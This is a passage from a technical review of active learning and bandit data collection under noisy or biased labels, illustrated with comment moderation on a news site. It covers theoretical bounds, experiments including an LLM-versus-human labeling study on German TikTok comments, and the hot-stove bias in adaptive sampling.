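The proof uses an artificial pool that shows where the ratio comes from. Nearly all comments are of one kind with an obvious label. The others, roughly a share 2ν of the pool when ε is small, belong to *d* − 1 rare kinds whose labels are almost random. The learner has to find out which label is more common in each rare kind. The imbalance is about ε/ν, so this takes on the order of ν²/ε² labels per kind, however the learner selects comments. Selection only lets it skip the obvious comments. With random sampling, only a share 2ν of the labels go to the rare kinds, so the learner needs about 1/(2ν) times as many in total. As ν grows, obvious comments make up less of the pool,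 so skipping them helps less.

For two decades it was unclear whether selection could help every type of classifier when labels contain errors, because the known guarantees included extra factors such as the disagreement coefficient θ. Hanneke removed these factors from the leading term in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. That term is always smaller than the number of labels random sampling needs, by a factor proportional to ν.

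These results concern algorithms designed to cope with errors, and uncertainty sampling is not one of them. If moderators are equally likely to label some kind of comment either way, its score stays near 0.5 however many labels they provide, and uncertainty sampling keeps selecting it. Hanneke and Yang avoid this waste with an algorithm that also estimates how variable the labels are and limits how many queries it makes about the noisiest cases.

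### More wrong labels, or worse ones

Errors on hard cases could hurt an active learner by giving it more wrong labels, or by putting wrong labels near the boundary, where they may do more damage than the same number elsewhere. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tried to separate these two effects on three public datasets: breast cancer cases (569), banknotes (1,372) and events recorded by the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope (19,020).

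Each run started with 20 correct labels. A logistic regression classifier then received five more labels at a time, up to 120, for cases chosen at random or by uncertainty sampling. Uy ran 100 pairs of trials on each dataset. Within a pair, both methods had the same data split and the same list of cases that would receive wrong labels, so they could differ only in which cases they selected.

The average error rate ranged from zero to 30%. In one condition, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with the difficulty of the case but stayed below 45%. A separate model trained on correct labels estimated the difficulty. If the average difficulty were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, an average error rate of 10% would mean about 2% on the easiest cases and 41.5% on the hardest.

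The main measure was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, averaged over the whole run. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.77 percentage points on the breast cancer data, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC. In a longer run on the breast cancer data, the lead peaked at 2.47 points after 35 labels and had fallen to 0.27 after 400.

On the breast cancer data, errors on hard cases reduced this lead more than constant errors did, by an extra 0.84 to 1.26 points at every tested error rate from 2.5% to 20%. There was no reliable difference on the other two datasets. Uncertainty sampling's average lead over the whole run never fell below zero on any dataset, even with 30% of labels wrong, so by this measure the experiment found no amplification.

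To test whether the location of errors matters, Uy ran uncertainty sampling with errors concentrated on hard cases and measured the share of collected labels that were wrong. Uy then ran it again with errors at that higher rate on all cases. On the news site, this would mean comparing moderators who mislabel 30% of cases near the boundary and 5% elsewhere with moderators who mislabel 22.5% everywhere. Uncertainty sampling would collect 22.5% wrong labels from either group, so only the location of the errors would differ.

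If errors near the boundary were especially harmful, the first group should produce the worse classifier. In 24 comparisons after 120 labels, Uy found no statistically reliable case of this. In two comparisons on MAGIC, errors on hard cases did less harm, by 1.38 and 1.89 points. Uy does not identify the cause, but it may be that the penalty in logistic regression for contradicting a label is larger far from the boundary, so a wrong label on an easy case can move the boundary further. The matching was approximate because it equalized the average share of wrong labels across runs and only at the end, so the comparisons could have missed a small effect of location.

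The choice of metric made a bigger difference on MAGIC than the label errors did. With correct labels throughout, uncertainty sampling ended 1.12 points ahead of random sampling on balanced accuracy but 2.21 points behind on average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks gamma rays above background events. When the classifier could accept at most 1% of background events, the share of gamma rays it found was 3.20 points lower than after random sampling, and at a 10% limit it was 9.23 points lower. The dataset's documentation treats accepting background as the worse mistake, so these limits are the ones that matter to its users. A news site that deletes comments automatically only when it is nearly certain would have similar priorities. Labels for comments with middling scores probably help to place the boundary but are less useful for identifying which high-scoring comments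 are safest to delete.

Results with neural networks have also been mixed. *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste, 2020) reports experiments on sorting small photographs into ten classes, with up to 10% of the labels shuffled at random. One selection rule, BALD, selects cases on which randomly altered copies of the network disagree. After 5,000 correct labels, its test loss was 0.65, against 0.71 for random sampling (lower is better). With 10% of labels shuffled, it fell slightly behind, at 0.78 against 0.76, though by 20,000 labels it led again. The paper concludes that errors reduce the gain from active learning, but for a simpler rule based on the entropy of the network's predictions, the lead over random sampling at 20,000 labels grew from 0.04 to 0.10 when labels were shuffled. Because the errors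 were random, neither rule would on average collect more than its share of wrong labels, so any harm had to come from the effect of those labels on the network and its later choices.

### Letting moderators decline

The site could add a "can't tell" button. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) showed that a labeler who declines to answer hard questions can be far more useful than one who guesses, because the refusals indicate where the decision boundary is.

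In the simplest version, the algorithm looks for a threshold on a line. It repeatedly asks the labeler about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the remaining range. If the labeler declines significantly more often at the midpoint than at the lower quarter point, the threshold must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the lowest quarter. It also discards that quarter if most of the answers at the lower quarter point put that point below the threshold. The same tests apply at the upper end, and the search continues in the remaining three quarters.

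Two labelers can be equally unhelpful near the boundary yet require very different numbers of queries. At distance Δ from the boundary, the first always answers but is wrong with probability ½(1 − Δ^γ). The second declines to answer with probability 1 − Δ^γ and is otherwise always right. The exponent γ sets how quickly each labeler improves with distance. To place the threshold within ε, the algorithm needs about 1/ε^(2γ) queries with the first labeler and 1/ε^γ with the second. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries against 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. At distance ε, the first labeler is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, and detecting a difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² answers. The second labeler answers only about once in 1/ε queries, but one answer is enough because it is always right.

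The algorithm doesn't need to know these rates in advance, but the labeler must decline at least as often nearer the boundary as further away, and be wrong no more than half the time when answering. The large saving also requires the refusal rate to keep rising toward the boundary. If a labeler declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the refusals don't show where in that range the threshold lies, and the algorithm has to rely on the noisy answers. Moderators who miss a local insult would not press "can't tell", because they see nothing doubtful in it.

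The classifier can instead abstain on hard cases. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), the learner abstains only on cases whose labels are nearly random, so it doesn't keep requesting labels for them. It needs exponentially fewer labels than active learning without this option. On the news site, someone would still have to decide what to do with the comments the classifier abstained on.

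### A second label or a new comment

Another option is to request more labels for the same comment. As *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* recounts, Sheng and colleagues studied in 2008 how repeated labels from several unreliable labelers can improve a dataset. Lin, Mausam and Weld brought relabeling into active learning in 2016 under the name "re-active learning". The site then has to decide whether to relabel an old comment or label a new one.

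Suppose the budget covers 700 labels near the boundary, each with an independent 30% chance of being wrong. Labeling 233 comments three times each and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 21.6%, but the classifier can still learn more from 700 comments labeled once. If the comments are so alike that the classifier in effect pools their labels, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by an average of 280 among the 700 single labels, or 11.5 standard deviations. Among the 233 majority labels, the average margin is about 133, or 10.5 standard deviations. Taking a majority discards information because it treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one.

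Relabeling makes more sense when comments are too different to group together, when few similar ones are left in the pool, or when finding a comment costs more than labeling it. But it always depends on the second label being independent of the first, which isn't the case when a moderator repeats the same mistake. Theoretical work often assumes this independence. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023), for example, the learner can query any point and receive a random sample of its label.

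### Choosing around suspected errors

*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* advises against relabeling a case if the annotator would probably repeat the mistake and the pool contains similar cases that can replace it. Its method, noise-aware active sampling, is meant for small budgets of a few labels per class. With so few labels, many selection rules try to cover the pool by picking a case that resembles many others and treating those neighbors as covered. If the annotator mislabels the chosen case, the wrong label represents all of its neighbors, and nothing in the rule leads it to pick another case from among them.

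The noise-aware version adds a filter that runs after each small batch. In one form of the filter, several simple classifiers, each fitted to part of the labeled data, vote on every label, and the filter flags a label if fewer than half agree with it. The selection rule treats the area around a flagged case as uncovered and picks another case there. But when errors cluster on hard cases, repeatedly returning to the same area would waste the budget. A weighted variant lowers the priority of areas around flagged cases, and lowers it more when the filter has flagged a larger share of all labels.

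On photographs with simulated errors, the method improved several coverage-based rules. It still helped when the researchers replaced the filter with one that identified wrong labels perfectly, so at least part of the gain comes from returning to areas that only seemed covered. On photographs with human labels, 40.2% of which were wrong, the weighted variant generally did best, by a small margin.

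The filter relies on a wrong label being different from the labels of similar comments. If the moderators mislabel an entire cluster in the same way, the labels match and the filter keeps them all. The filter can also discard a correct but unusual label, such as when the moderators first label a polite threat as abusive and the comments most similar to it are mild and acceptable.

### Matching comments to moderators

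If some moderators are better than others, the site can give the hard comments to the best ones. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* presents OLAS, a method that chooses cases and labelers together. In one of its formulas, the chance of a wrong label is *e*(1 − *a*), where *e* is the entropy of the classifier's prediction and *a* is the labeler's accuracy. To minimize the highest chance of error, the most accurate labeler should take the most uncertain cases up to capacity, the next most accurate should take the next most uncertain, and so on.

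The method also excludes any pairing whose estimated chance of error exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.2, a moderator with 90% accuracy can receive a comment with entropy 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. For a moderator with 60% accuracy, the same comment would give 0.24, so that moderator receives only comments with entropy of 0.5 or less.

The simulations include an example of amplification: when the site assigned labelers at random, selecting the most uncertain cases gave a worse classifier than selecting at random on four of five datasets under this formula. On one of the four, a collection of emails, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.879 with uncertainty sampling and 0.904 with random sampling. Uy's experiment found no such reversal. An important difference is that Uy used a separate model to decide which cases were hard for the supervisor, whereas in these simulations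 the learner's own current uncertainty raised the error rate. That ties errors closely to selection and makes a large covariance much more likely.

OLAS itself did much better in these simulations, scoring 0.778 on a heart disease dataset where no other method exceeded 0.404. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its estimated error reached 0.2, and OLAS avoided almost every wrong label because it rejected pairings above the same limit. The paper acknowledges this. Another test used genre labels that real crowd workers gave to music clips, although a fitted model had to fill in most of the answers. OLAS scored 0.682 on this test, slightly below the 0.690 for ordinary uncertainty sampling with the same principle for assigning labelers. Uncertainty sampling with random assignment scored 0.671.

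To use the method, a site needs some comments with known correct labels so that it can estimate each moderator's accuracy. The method also assumes that people struggle with the same comments as the classifier. This is doubtful early in training, because a classifier fitted to 50 comments may be unsure about many that any moderator would judge correctly. If the classifier is unsure about a local insult, OLAS sends it to the most accurate moderator, even if that person lives abroad and is the least likely to recognize it.

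## Systematic errors that selection by uncertainty does not find

Moderators who miss the local insult every time can do more lasting damage than moderators who make five times as many mistakes at random. To see why, it helps to separate two measures, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, does. A classifier's risk is its error rate against the truth. Its disagreement rate is how often it differs from the supervisor's labels, and the site can estimate only this second figure from the labels it collects. If every label has the same chance η of being wrong, then

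disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) · risk

With η = 10%, a classifier with a 2% error rate disagrees with the moderators 11.6% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate disagrees 14% of the time. The better classifier still disagrees less, so with enough labels the site will choose it. But if the moderators always pass the insult, which occurs in 2% of comments, and label everything else correctly, a perfect classifier disagrees with 2% of their labels, while one that errs only by passing the insult disagrees with none. The site will then choose the worse classifier, and more labels will only make it more confident in that choice.

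*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives an exact formula for linear regression, where the supervisor supplies numbers instead of categories. With *n* labels and *d* features, the learner's expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is

*B* + τ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1)

where τ² is the variance of the supervisor's random error and *B* measures its systematic error. Take *d* = 10, τ² = 1 and *B* = 0.05. The total is 0.15 after 111 labels, 0.06 after 1,011 and 0.051 after 10,011, and it never falls below 0.05. A slightly biased supervisor can still be the better choice when labels are scarce. If the alternative is unbiased labels with twice the random variance, the biased supervisor wins up to about 210 labels and loses after that.

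Some systematic errors are harmless for some purposes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes a simulation in which every score is one unit too high, which leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Such a shift would not affect a site that reviews the most severe comments first, but errors that affect only one kind of comment can change the order of review.

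### How the doubt disappears

Suppose the classifier scores comments containing the insult at (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of such comments the moderators have labeled and *a* is the number they called abusive. Before any labels the score is 0.5, so uncertainty sampling selects one of these comments. The moderators mark it acceptable and the score falls to 0.33. After a second such label it is 0.25, and after eight it is 0.1. By then many other comments lie closer to 0.5, and uncertainty sampling selects those instead.

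Random mistakes leave the classifier more uncertain than systematic ones do. If the moderators recognized the insult but mislabeled it 30% of the time, eight labels might include six "abusive" and two "acceptable", for a score of 0.7, and further labels would keep the score near that value. The entropy of the classifier's prediction would be 0.88 bits, against 0.47 bits at a score of 0.1, so these comments would remain stronger candidates for selection. Entropy measures uncertainty about the moderators' next label, which is very low when they always label the insult acceptable.

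When moderators make an error less consistently, the model remains uncertain. If they miss the insult 60% of the time, the score settles near 0.4, and uncertainty sampling may request hundreds of labels for such comments, most of them wrong.

### Two worlds with the same labels

No cleverer selection rule can solve this using the supervisor's labels alone. Let *f* and *g* be two ways of labeling every comment, identical except on a set *B*, here the comments with the insult. Under *f* they are abusive, and under *g* they are acceptable. Consider two worlds:

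- In the first, *f* is correct, but the moderators report *g*.
- In the second, *g* is correct, and the moderators report *g*.

Given the same pool and, if it uses chance, the same random draws, any selection rule makes the same first pick in both worlds, because there are no labels yet. The moderators give that comment the same label in both worlds, so the second pick is based on the same information and is also the same. This continues until the budget runs out, so both runs end with identical labels and an identical classifier *h*.

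On every comment in *B*, *h* agrees with either *f* or *g* but not both. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore satisfy

err₁(*h*) + err₂(*h*) ≥ P(*B*)

where P(*B*) is the share of comments in *B*. If that share is 2%, the classifier must have an error rate of at least 1% in one of the worlds. Copying the moderators gives 2% in the first and can give zero in the second. Flipping a coin for every comment with the insult gives 1% in each.

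The argument applies equally to random sampling, voting, and a site that labels its entire pool. It also holds when the moderators are inconsistent. If 60% of their labels for the insult are "acceptable", the insult may be abusive and mislabeled 60% of the time, or acceptable and mislabeled 40% of the time. The bounded noise assumption rules out the first possibility. Uy ruled it out too, so uncertainty sampling's good results in that experiment are not evidence about blind spots.

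Choosing between the worlds requires an assumption or evidence from outside the labels. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, a 2021 paper on errors that vary from case to case, lists several assumptions researchers have tried. The most common is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but a blind spot violates this assumption by definition. Others limit the error rate or require extra information about how the errors arise.

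Several labels for each comment can replace some of these assumptions. According to a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), three noisy labels of the same case are enough to recover its error rates, provided that each label is "informative". For two classes, this means that the chance of the label "abusive" must depend on whether the comment really is abusive. Moderators who allow the insult whatever its meaning fail this condition. Moderators who consistently give the wrong label meet it, but the theorem behind the result leaves open which class is which, so someone still has to know that.

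Fairness research has used assumptions about groups to identify biased labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) supposes that an unbiased labeling exists and that a possibly biased labeler tried to match it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) assumes that two groups have the same true share of positive cases, so a difference in the recorded shares is a sign of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives conditions that a dataset must meet if biased labeling produced it from a world where the groups are equal. In its examples, one dataset fails the conditions and so probably did not arise this way, while the other passes, which shows only that it might have. If the groups really do differ, a correction that assumes they are equal would change labels that were right.

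Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a class of linear learners, a few numbers summarizing the true target are enough to determine how much a learner would gain from an imperfect supervisor, but unlabeled data is not. Getting those numbers requires some correct labels, and so does searching for comments that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

### What importance weighting converges to

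Importance weighting repairs the proportions of the sample, and its guarantee of consistency can sound like a guarantee of correctness. Write *s*(*x*) for the label that the moderators give comment *x*. If the loss counts mistakes, the weighted estimate *L_T*(*h*) that Beygelzimer and colleagues use has the average

E[*L_T*(*h*)] = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x*))

This is the disagreement rate, not the risk. Their theorem covers any joint distribution of cases and labels, including those in which the labels are wrong. As labels accumulate, the method approaches the best imitation of the moderators, meaning the lowest rate of disagreement with them that any available classifier can reach. The same holds for the version in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), whose estimator also uses only the labels it has requested.

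The weights can increase a blind spot's influence. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments contain the insult, and the classifier is so confident about these that the rule selects each with probability 0.04. The moderators will mislabel about eight, and each counts 25 times, so together they carry the weight of all 200. Selection reduced the number of wrong labels in the training data, but weighting restores their full share, so the learner inherits the error as it would under random sampling.

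A classifier that imitates the supervisor as closely as it can may still be more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the classifier sees only a comment's profanity score, and comments with the insult that the moderators wrongly pass score 95, like many others that the moderators correctly call abusive. No threshold can pass the insult without passing those as well, so the classifier that disagrees least with the moderators correctly flags them all, including the 2% with the insult. A more flexible classifier, which could recognize the insult, would copy the moderators' mistake. Li and Cai make a related point about their linear learners. A supervisor's value depends on what remains of its errors after the learner has fitted them, which may be hard to tell from the errors themselves.

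### Mistakes that every annotator shares

Real annotations contain cases that look like a blind spot shared by a whole crowd. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, ten freelancers sorted 3,000 news items into four topics and were right 74% of the time on average. All ten were wrong on 89 items. If their mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every item, the expected number would have been well under one. Every annotator was also wrong on 36 of 3,000 consumer complaints, with ten annotators, and on 16 of 3,000 film plots, with nine.

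The same study compared eight ways of choosing cases and annotators, and those that collected several labels for the same case tended to do best. On the film plots, where annotators were right only 56% of the time, one of these methods added about four cases per round, three of them correctly labeled. It did better than a method that added about 27 cases per round, only 13 of them correctly labeled. Repeated labels were worthwhile for ordinary mistakes, but they would only have confirmed the wrong answer for the 89 news items.

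The annotators may also have been right. One of the 89 items reports that currency traders expect the dollar to fall. Nine annotators labeled it business and one labeled it sports, while the dataset's own label is world news. Many readers would agree with the nine. The annotators' labels could reflect a shared mistake, an error in the dataset's labels, or two categories that overlap.

### Disagreement that is not error

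*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotation error from human label variation, which is plausible differences between people's labels due to subjectivity or ambiguity. Both can occur on the same case. Active learning usually assumes that each case has one true label, that the supervisor gives it without error and that all cases cost the same to label. Researchers studying unreliable labelers have dropped the assumption of an error-free supervisor, and sometimes that of equal cost, but they have mostly kept the assumption of one true label, so they treat disagreement as noise to remove.

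If 60% of readers find a comment abusive, 0.6 is the correct score. Uncertainty sampling will keep selecting similar comments even though the model has nothing left to learn about them. Gruber and colleagues suggest letting the label itself be a probability or a distribution. They also want the site to choose both which comment to label and who labels it, and they describe a proposal to compare the model's uncertainty with the annotators' own. A comment would be worth another label when the model is unsure and the annotators are not, or the reverse.

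This adds a third explanation for a 60–40 split, and we cannot distinguish it from the other two using the labels alone. Gruber and colleagues point out that the usual reasoning is circular, because people infer from disagreement that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. They review one way to avoid this, from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which annotators explain their labels and then judge in a second round whether each label and its explanation are valid. This produces new evidence, but annotators who share a blind spot could approve each other's explanations.

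### Hate speech on TikTok

A language model is a convenient supervisor for studying systematic error because it gives similar answers to similar cases and can label an entire pool. It can also be a good supervisor. In the experiments of *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026), active learning with labels from a mixture of small language models produced results comparable to those from human labels. Combining models removes errors that they don't share. Xia and colleagues warn that the active learning loop can amplify a model's own tendencies instead of correcting them.

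In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared people and models directly. They collected German-language comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model to keep the 25,974 that concerned immigration. To detect hostility toward immigrants, people and models answered the same two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were "yes".

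Six crowd workers labeled 5,000 of the comments. The 1,200 comments with several labels each became the evaluation set, and the 3,800 with a single label were available for training. The models were GPT-5.2, prompted with either the two questions or one overall question, and Qwen3.5, with reasoning on or off.

Hakimi and colleagues tested four active learning selection rules with four kinds of classifier, repeating everything ten times. Each run began with 30 labels and added 50 at a time up to 530. None of the rules reliably beat random sampling, whether the labels came from people, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. Selection by entropy came closest. Averaged over the learning curve and the four classifiers, its macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.658 against 0.647 for random sampling with human labels, 0.671 against 0.664 with GPT-5.2 and 0.635 against 0.628 with Qwen3.5. These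 differences are too small to count as a clear gain, but there was also no sign of amplification. The lack of a clear gain may be partly because the first model had already removed the irrelevant comments from the pool, and a good selection rule would otherwise have saved people from labeling those.

Model labels worked well in large numbers. GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool for $28, while the 3,800 human labels cost $316. The table shows macro-F1 for classifiers trained on each set without active learning.

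| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

With the full pool, GPT-5.2's labels produced a better classifier than human labels did in three of four cases, and Qwen3.5's labels did about as well as human ones. All of the classifiers were scored against the human majority vote, which if anything favors the human labels.

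Classifiers trained on human labels made between 2% and 14% of their errors with a confidence above 90%, depending on the type of classifier. The range was 11% to 30% after training on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% after training on Qwen3.5's. A moderation system that sends only doubtful comments to people would therefore catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on the two models' labels, and uncertainty sampling would be less likely to select them.

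This comparison involves full-pool training, so it does not show that active learning made the errors more confident. The model-labeled sets were also more than six times as large, and extra training data alone could make a classifier more confident. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' labels, but comparing confidence at 3,800 labels each would test this better.

Border control is the clearest candidate for a systematic error shared by the four model variants. People called 33% of the 51 comments on this topic hostile, while the variants flagged between 78% and 96%, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error. Classifiers trained on the models' labels also showed the pattern. The topic's share of their false alarms was four to five times its share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. But the test set had only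 about 11 comments on this topic, and leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, so a classifier can do badly on one topic with little effect on its overall score.

It is less certain whether the models were mistaken. The guidelines shown to both people and models list demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility, so the models may have followed the written rule more literally than the crowd did. But that does not explain why one variant flagged a comment that contained no demand or insult and said that the border had been protected before too.

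Checking a supervisor by its overall rates can miss disagreements with people about individual comments. Of 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 with the two questions flagged 63% and people flagged 66%, but they gave the same label to only half. Two labelers flagging independently at those rates would agree on about 54%. An assumption about the true share of hostile comments, like the equal shares that some fairness methods assume, would not have exposed the mismatch.

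### Labels biased against a group

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports the most direct experiments on systematic error in active learning. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and the quality of interest that is more common in one group than another. They add that data alone cannot show that this bias is present, which agrees with the argument about the two worlds, so their experiments needed a second set of labels to stand for the truth.

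The first dataset records whether American adults earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. Li and colleagues supposed that someone was using income as a stand-in for a quality equally common in both groups. They simulated the true labels by changing enough of the women's labels from "no" to "yes" to make the two rates equal. The learner saw only the original labels, starting with ten and adding one at a time up to 200.

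The second dataset has 1,471 tweets, some in African American English, which annotators often mistake for offensive language. About ten crowd workers labeled each tweet. To build a worst case, Li and colleagues gave the learner the label from whichever of them showed the most bias against the dialect. For the ground truth, they used labels from an earlier project that had told its annotators to consider context.

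The study compared random sampling, uncertainty sampling and three rules designed to reduce unfairness. As labels accumulated, the accuracy gap between the groups generally shrank when measured against the biased labels and grew when measured against the better ones. All five rules, including random sampling, showed a similar pattern. The gap grew because the learner got better at imitating a biased supervisor, so the growth by itself is not evidence that selection amplified the bias.

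The comparison between rules suggests that uncertainty sampling amplifies the supervisor's bias. On both datasets, it looked the fairest of the five rules when judged by the biased labels but had the widest gap between groups when judged by the better ones. With the same supervisor and the same number of labels, it left a wider gap than random sampling did. Uncertainty sampling may learn the supervisor's labels, including their bias, more efficiently, in which case random sampling might produce as wide a gap with more labels. But performance had already leveled off by the end of the runs, which counts against this explanation. The result concerns the gap between groups, not the total error, and rests on one simulated truth and one deliberately extreme choice of annotators.

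Some of the rules meant to help had a further problem, because they collect more labels from whichever group the classifier does worse on. If a classifier predicted a low income for every woman, it would be right about 90% of the time by the recorded labels but only about two-thirds of the time by the simulated truth. Women therefore looked like the group on which the classifier did better, and a rule that measured accuracy by the recorded labels would collect more labels from men.

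The initial set of labeled cases can matter as well. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) started active learning from 150 different sets of labeled cases, using data on criminal defendants compiled by the news organization ProPublica. A classifier that was unusually uncertain about a racial group at the start tended to remain so after 1,500 further labels. This finding concerns the classifier's uncertainty, not its errors.

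When labels are correct, selection by uncertainty can reduce performance gaps between groups. *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (2021) used synthetic images without labeling errors, in which either one group was rare or group membership was spuriously correlated with the class. Selecting images by the model's uncertainty narrowed the gap between groups, even without information about group membership. This method selects more examples from a group that is difficult for the classifier, which helps only if the supervisor labels that group correctly.

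## Bandit data collection and options abandoned too early

Uncertainty sampling selects a kind of comment less often once the classifier seems confident about it, while a bandit algorithm does so once that kind seems unrewarding. A few wrong labels can make a kind of comment seem unrewarding when it isn't, and because the algorithm then collects fewer labels for such comments, it may never collect enough to correct the mistake.

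### How bandit algorithms choose

Suppose the news site's bandit chooses among ten categories of suspicious comment, and the reward in each round is the severity, from 0 to 1, that a moderator gives one comment. An algorithm's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best category every time. If threats are the best category, with an average of 0.6, and spam averages 0.4, each round spent on spam adds 0.2 to the regret. A good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the algorithm keeps choosing worse categories at a steady rate.

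The simplest rule, greedy, picks the category with the highest average so far. The ε-greedy rule usually does the same, but with a small probability ε it picks a category at random.

Upper confidence bound algorithms add a bonus for categories with few labels. UCB1, a standard version, picks the category with the highest value of

*x̄* + √(2 log *t* / *n*)

where *x̄* is the category's average score, *n* the number of labels it has and *t* the number of rounds so far. After 1,000 rounds, a category that averages 0.5 over 400 labels has a value of 0.69. One that averages 0.3 over only 50 labels has a value of 0.83, so the algorithm picks it next.

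Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each category's possible average. It draws one value from each distribution and picks the category with the highest draw. A category with few labels has a wide distribution, so the method sometimes picks it despite a low average.

### The hot stove effect

If the first few threats get scores that are too low, the algorithm samples fewer threats, and their average score may stay too low. Scores that start too high get corrected, because the algorithm then samples more threats and later scores bring the average down. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. The paper used the effect to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and novelty. A learner can reduce the bias by adapting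 more slowly, but then it stays longer with options that really are bad.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a small example. Suppose half of all suspected threats and half of all suspected spam comments break the rules, and moderators label each comment 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. They label one comment from each category, then a third from the category that scored higher, or from threats if there is a tie. Threats miss out on the third label only if the first threat got a 0 and the spam comment a 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The estimate for threats then stays at 0, whereas another label would have raised it by a quarter on average. The estimate is therefore too low by ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 on average, even though every label is correct. If the true shares are μ₁ for threats and μ₂ for spam, the bias for threats is

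−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂

Spam's estimate is also too low on average. Nie and colleagues prove that this is true of every option under greedy, ε-greedy and a version of UCB, as long as the number of labels the option gets depends on its scores. In their simulations with two options and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the greedy rule still had an average bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. Under ε-greedy, the bias practically disappeared in long runs.

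The effect can occur even if the learner doesn't abandon an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the first average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's true mean is zero. After the extra samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to +1/6 on average, while one of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

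In this example the bias is proportional to the standard deviation. Careless moderators make scores more variable, so they strengthen the hot stove effect even if they are too harsh as often as too lenient.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula. If *N* is the number of times the algorithm samples an option and μ̂ is the average it observes, then

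E[μ̂] − μ = −Cov(μ̂, *N*) / E[*N*]

Under ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, higher scores lead to more samples, so the covariance is positive and the average is too low. Stopping when the results look good pushes the average upward. For example, if half of all threats are violations and the site labels threats until it finds the first violation, its estimate of that share will average 69%. Reporting only the option that did best also pushes the average upward, because that option has usually been lucky. A site that reads its own logs may therefore underestimate the categories it neglected and overestimate the one it chose.

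For UCB1, the bias in an option's average shrinks only slightly faster than the standard error. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derive a formula for the size of the bias in long experiments. For two equally good options with a standard deviation of 1, the formula's leading term puts each average 0.13 standard errors too low after 1,000 rounds and 0.10 after a million. For many purposes, a bias this small doesn't matter. Rules that explore more have less bias but more regret.

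### Three labels or twenty-one

Whether further labels would correct a bad first impression depends on how often the supervisor is wrong. Take a group of similar comments, all abusive, and suppose the learner judges the whole group by the majority of the labels it has collected. If moderators are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three labels is wrong with probability

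3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The table compares this with 21 labels, and with moderators who are right only 30% of the time.

| Moderators are right | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 21 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| 30% of the time | 78.4% | 97.4% |

Now suppose there are 100 such groups and the site can collect 2,100 labels. If it collects 21 for each group and moderators are right 70% of the time, it will misjudge about three groups. If it instead drops every group that looks acceptable after three labels and uses the remaining labels on the others, it will misjudge about 22. The moderators and the total number of labels are the same in both cases, so the additional errors are due to amplification.

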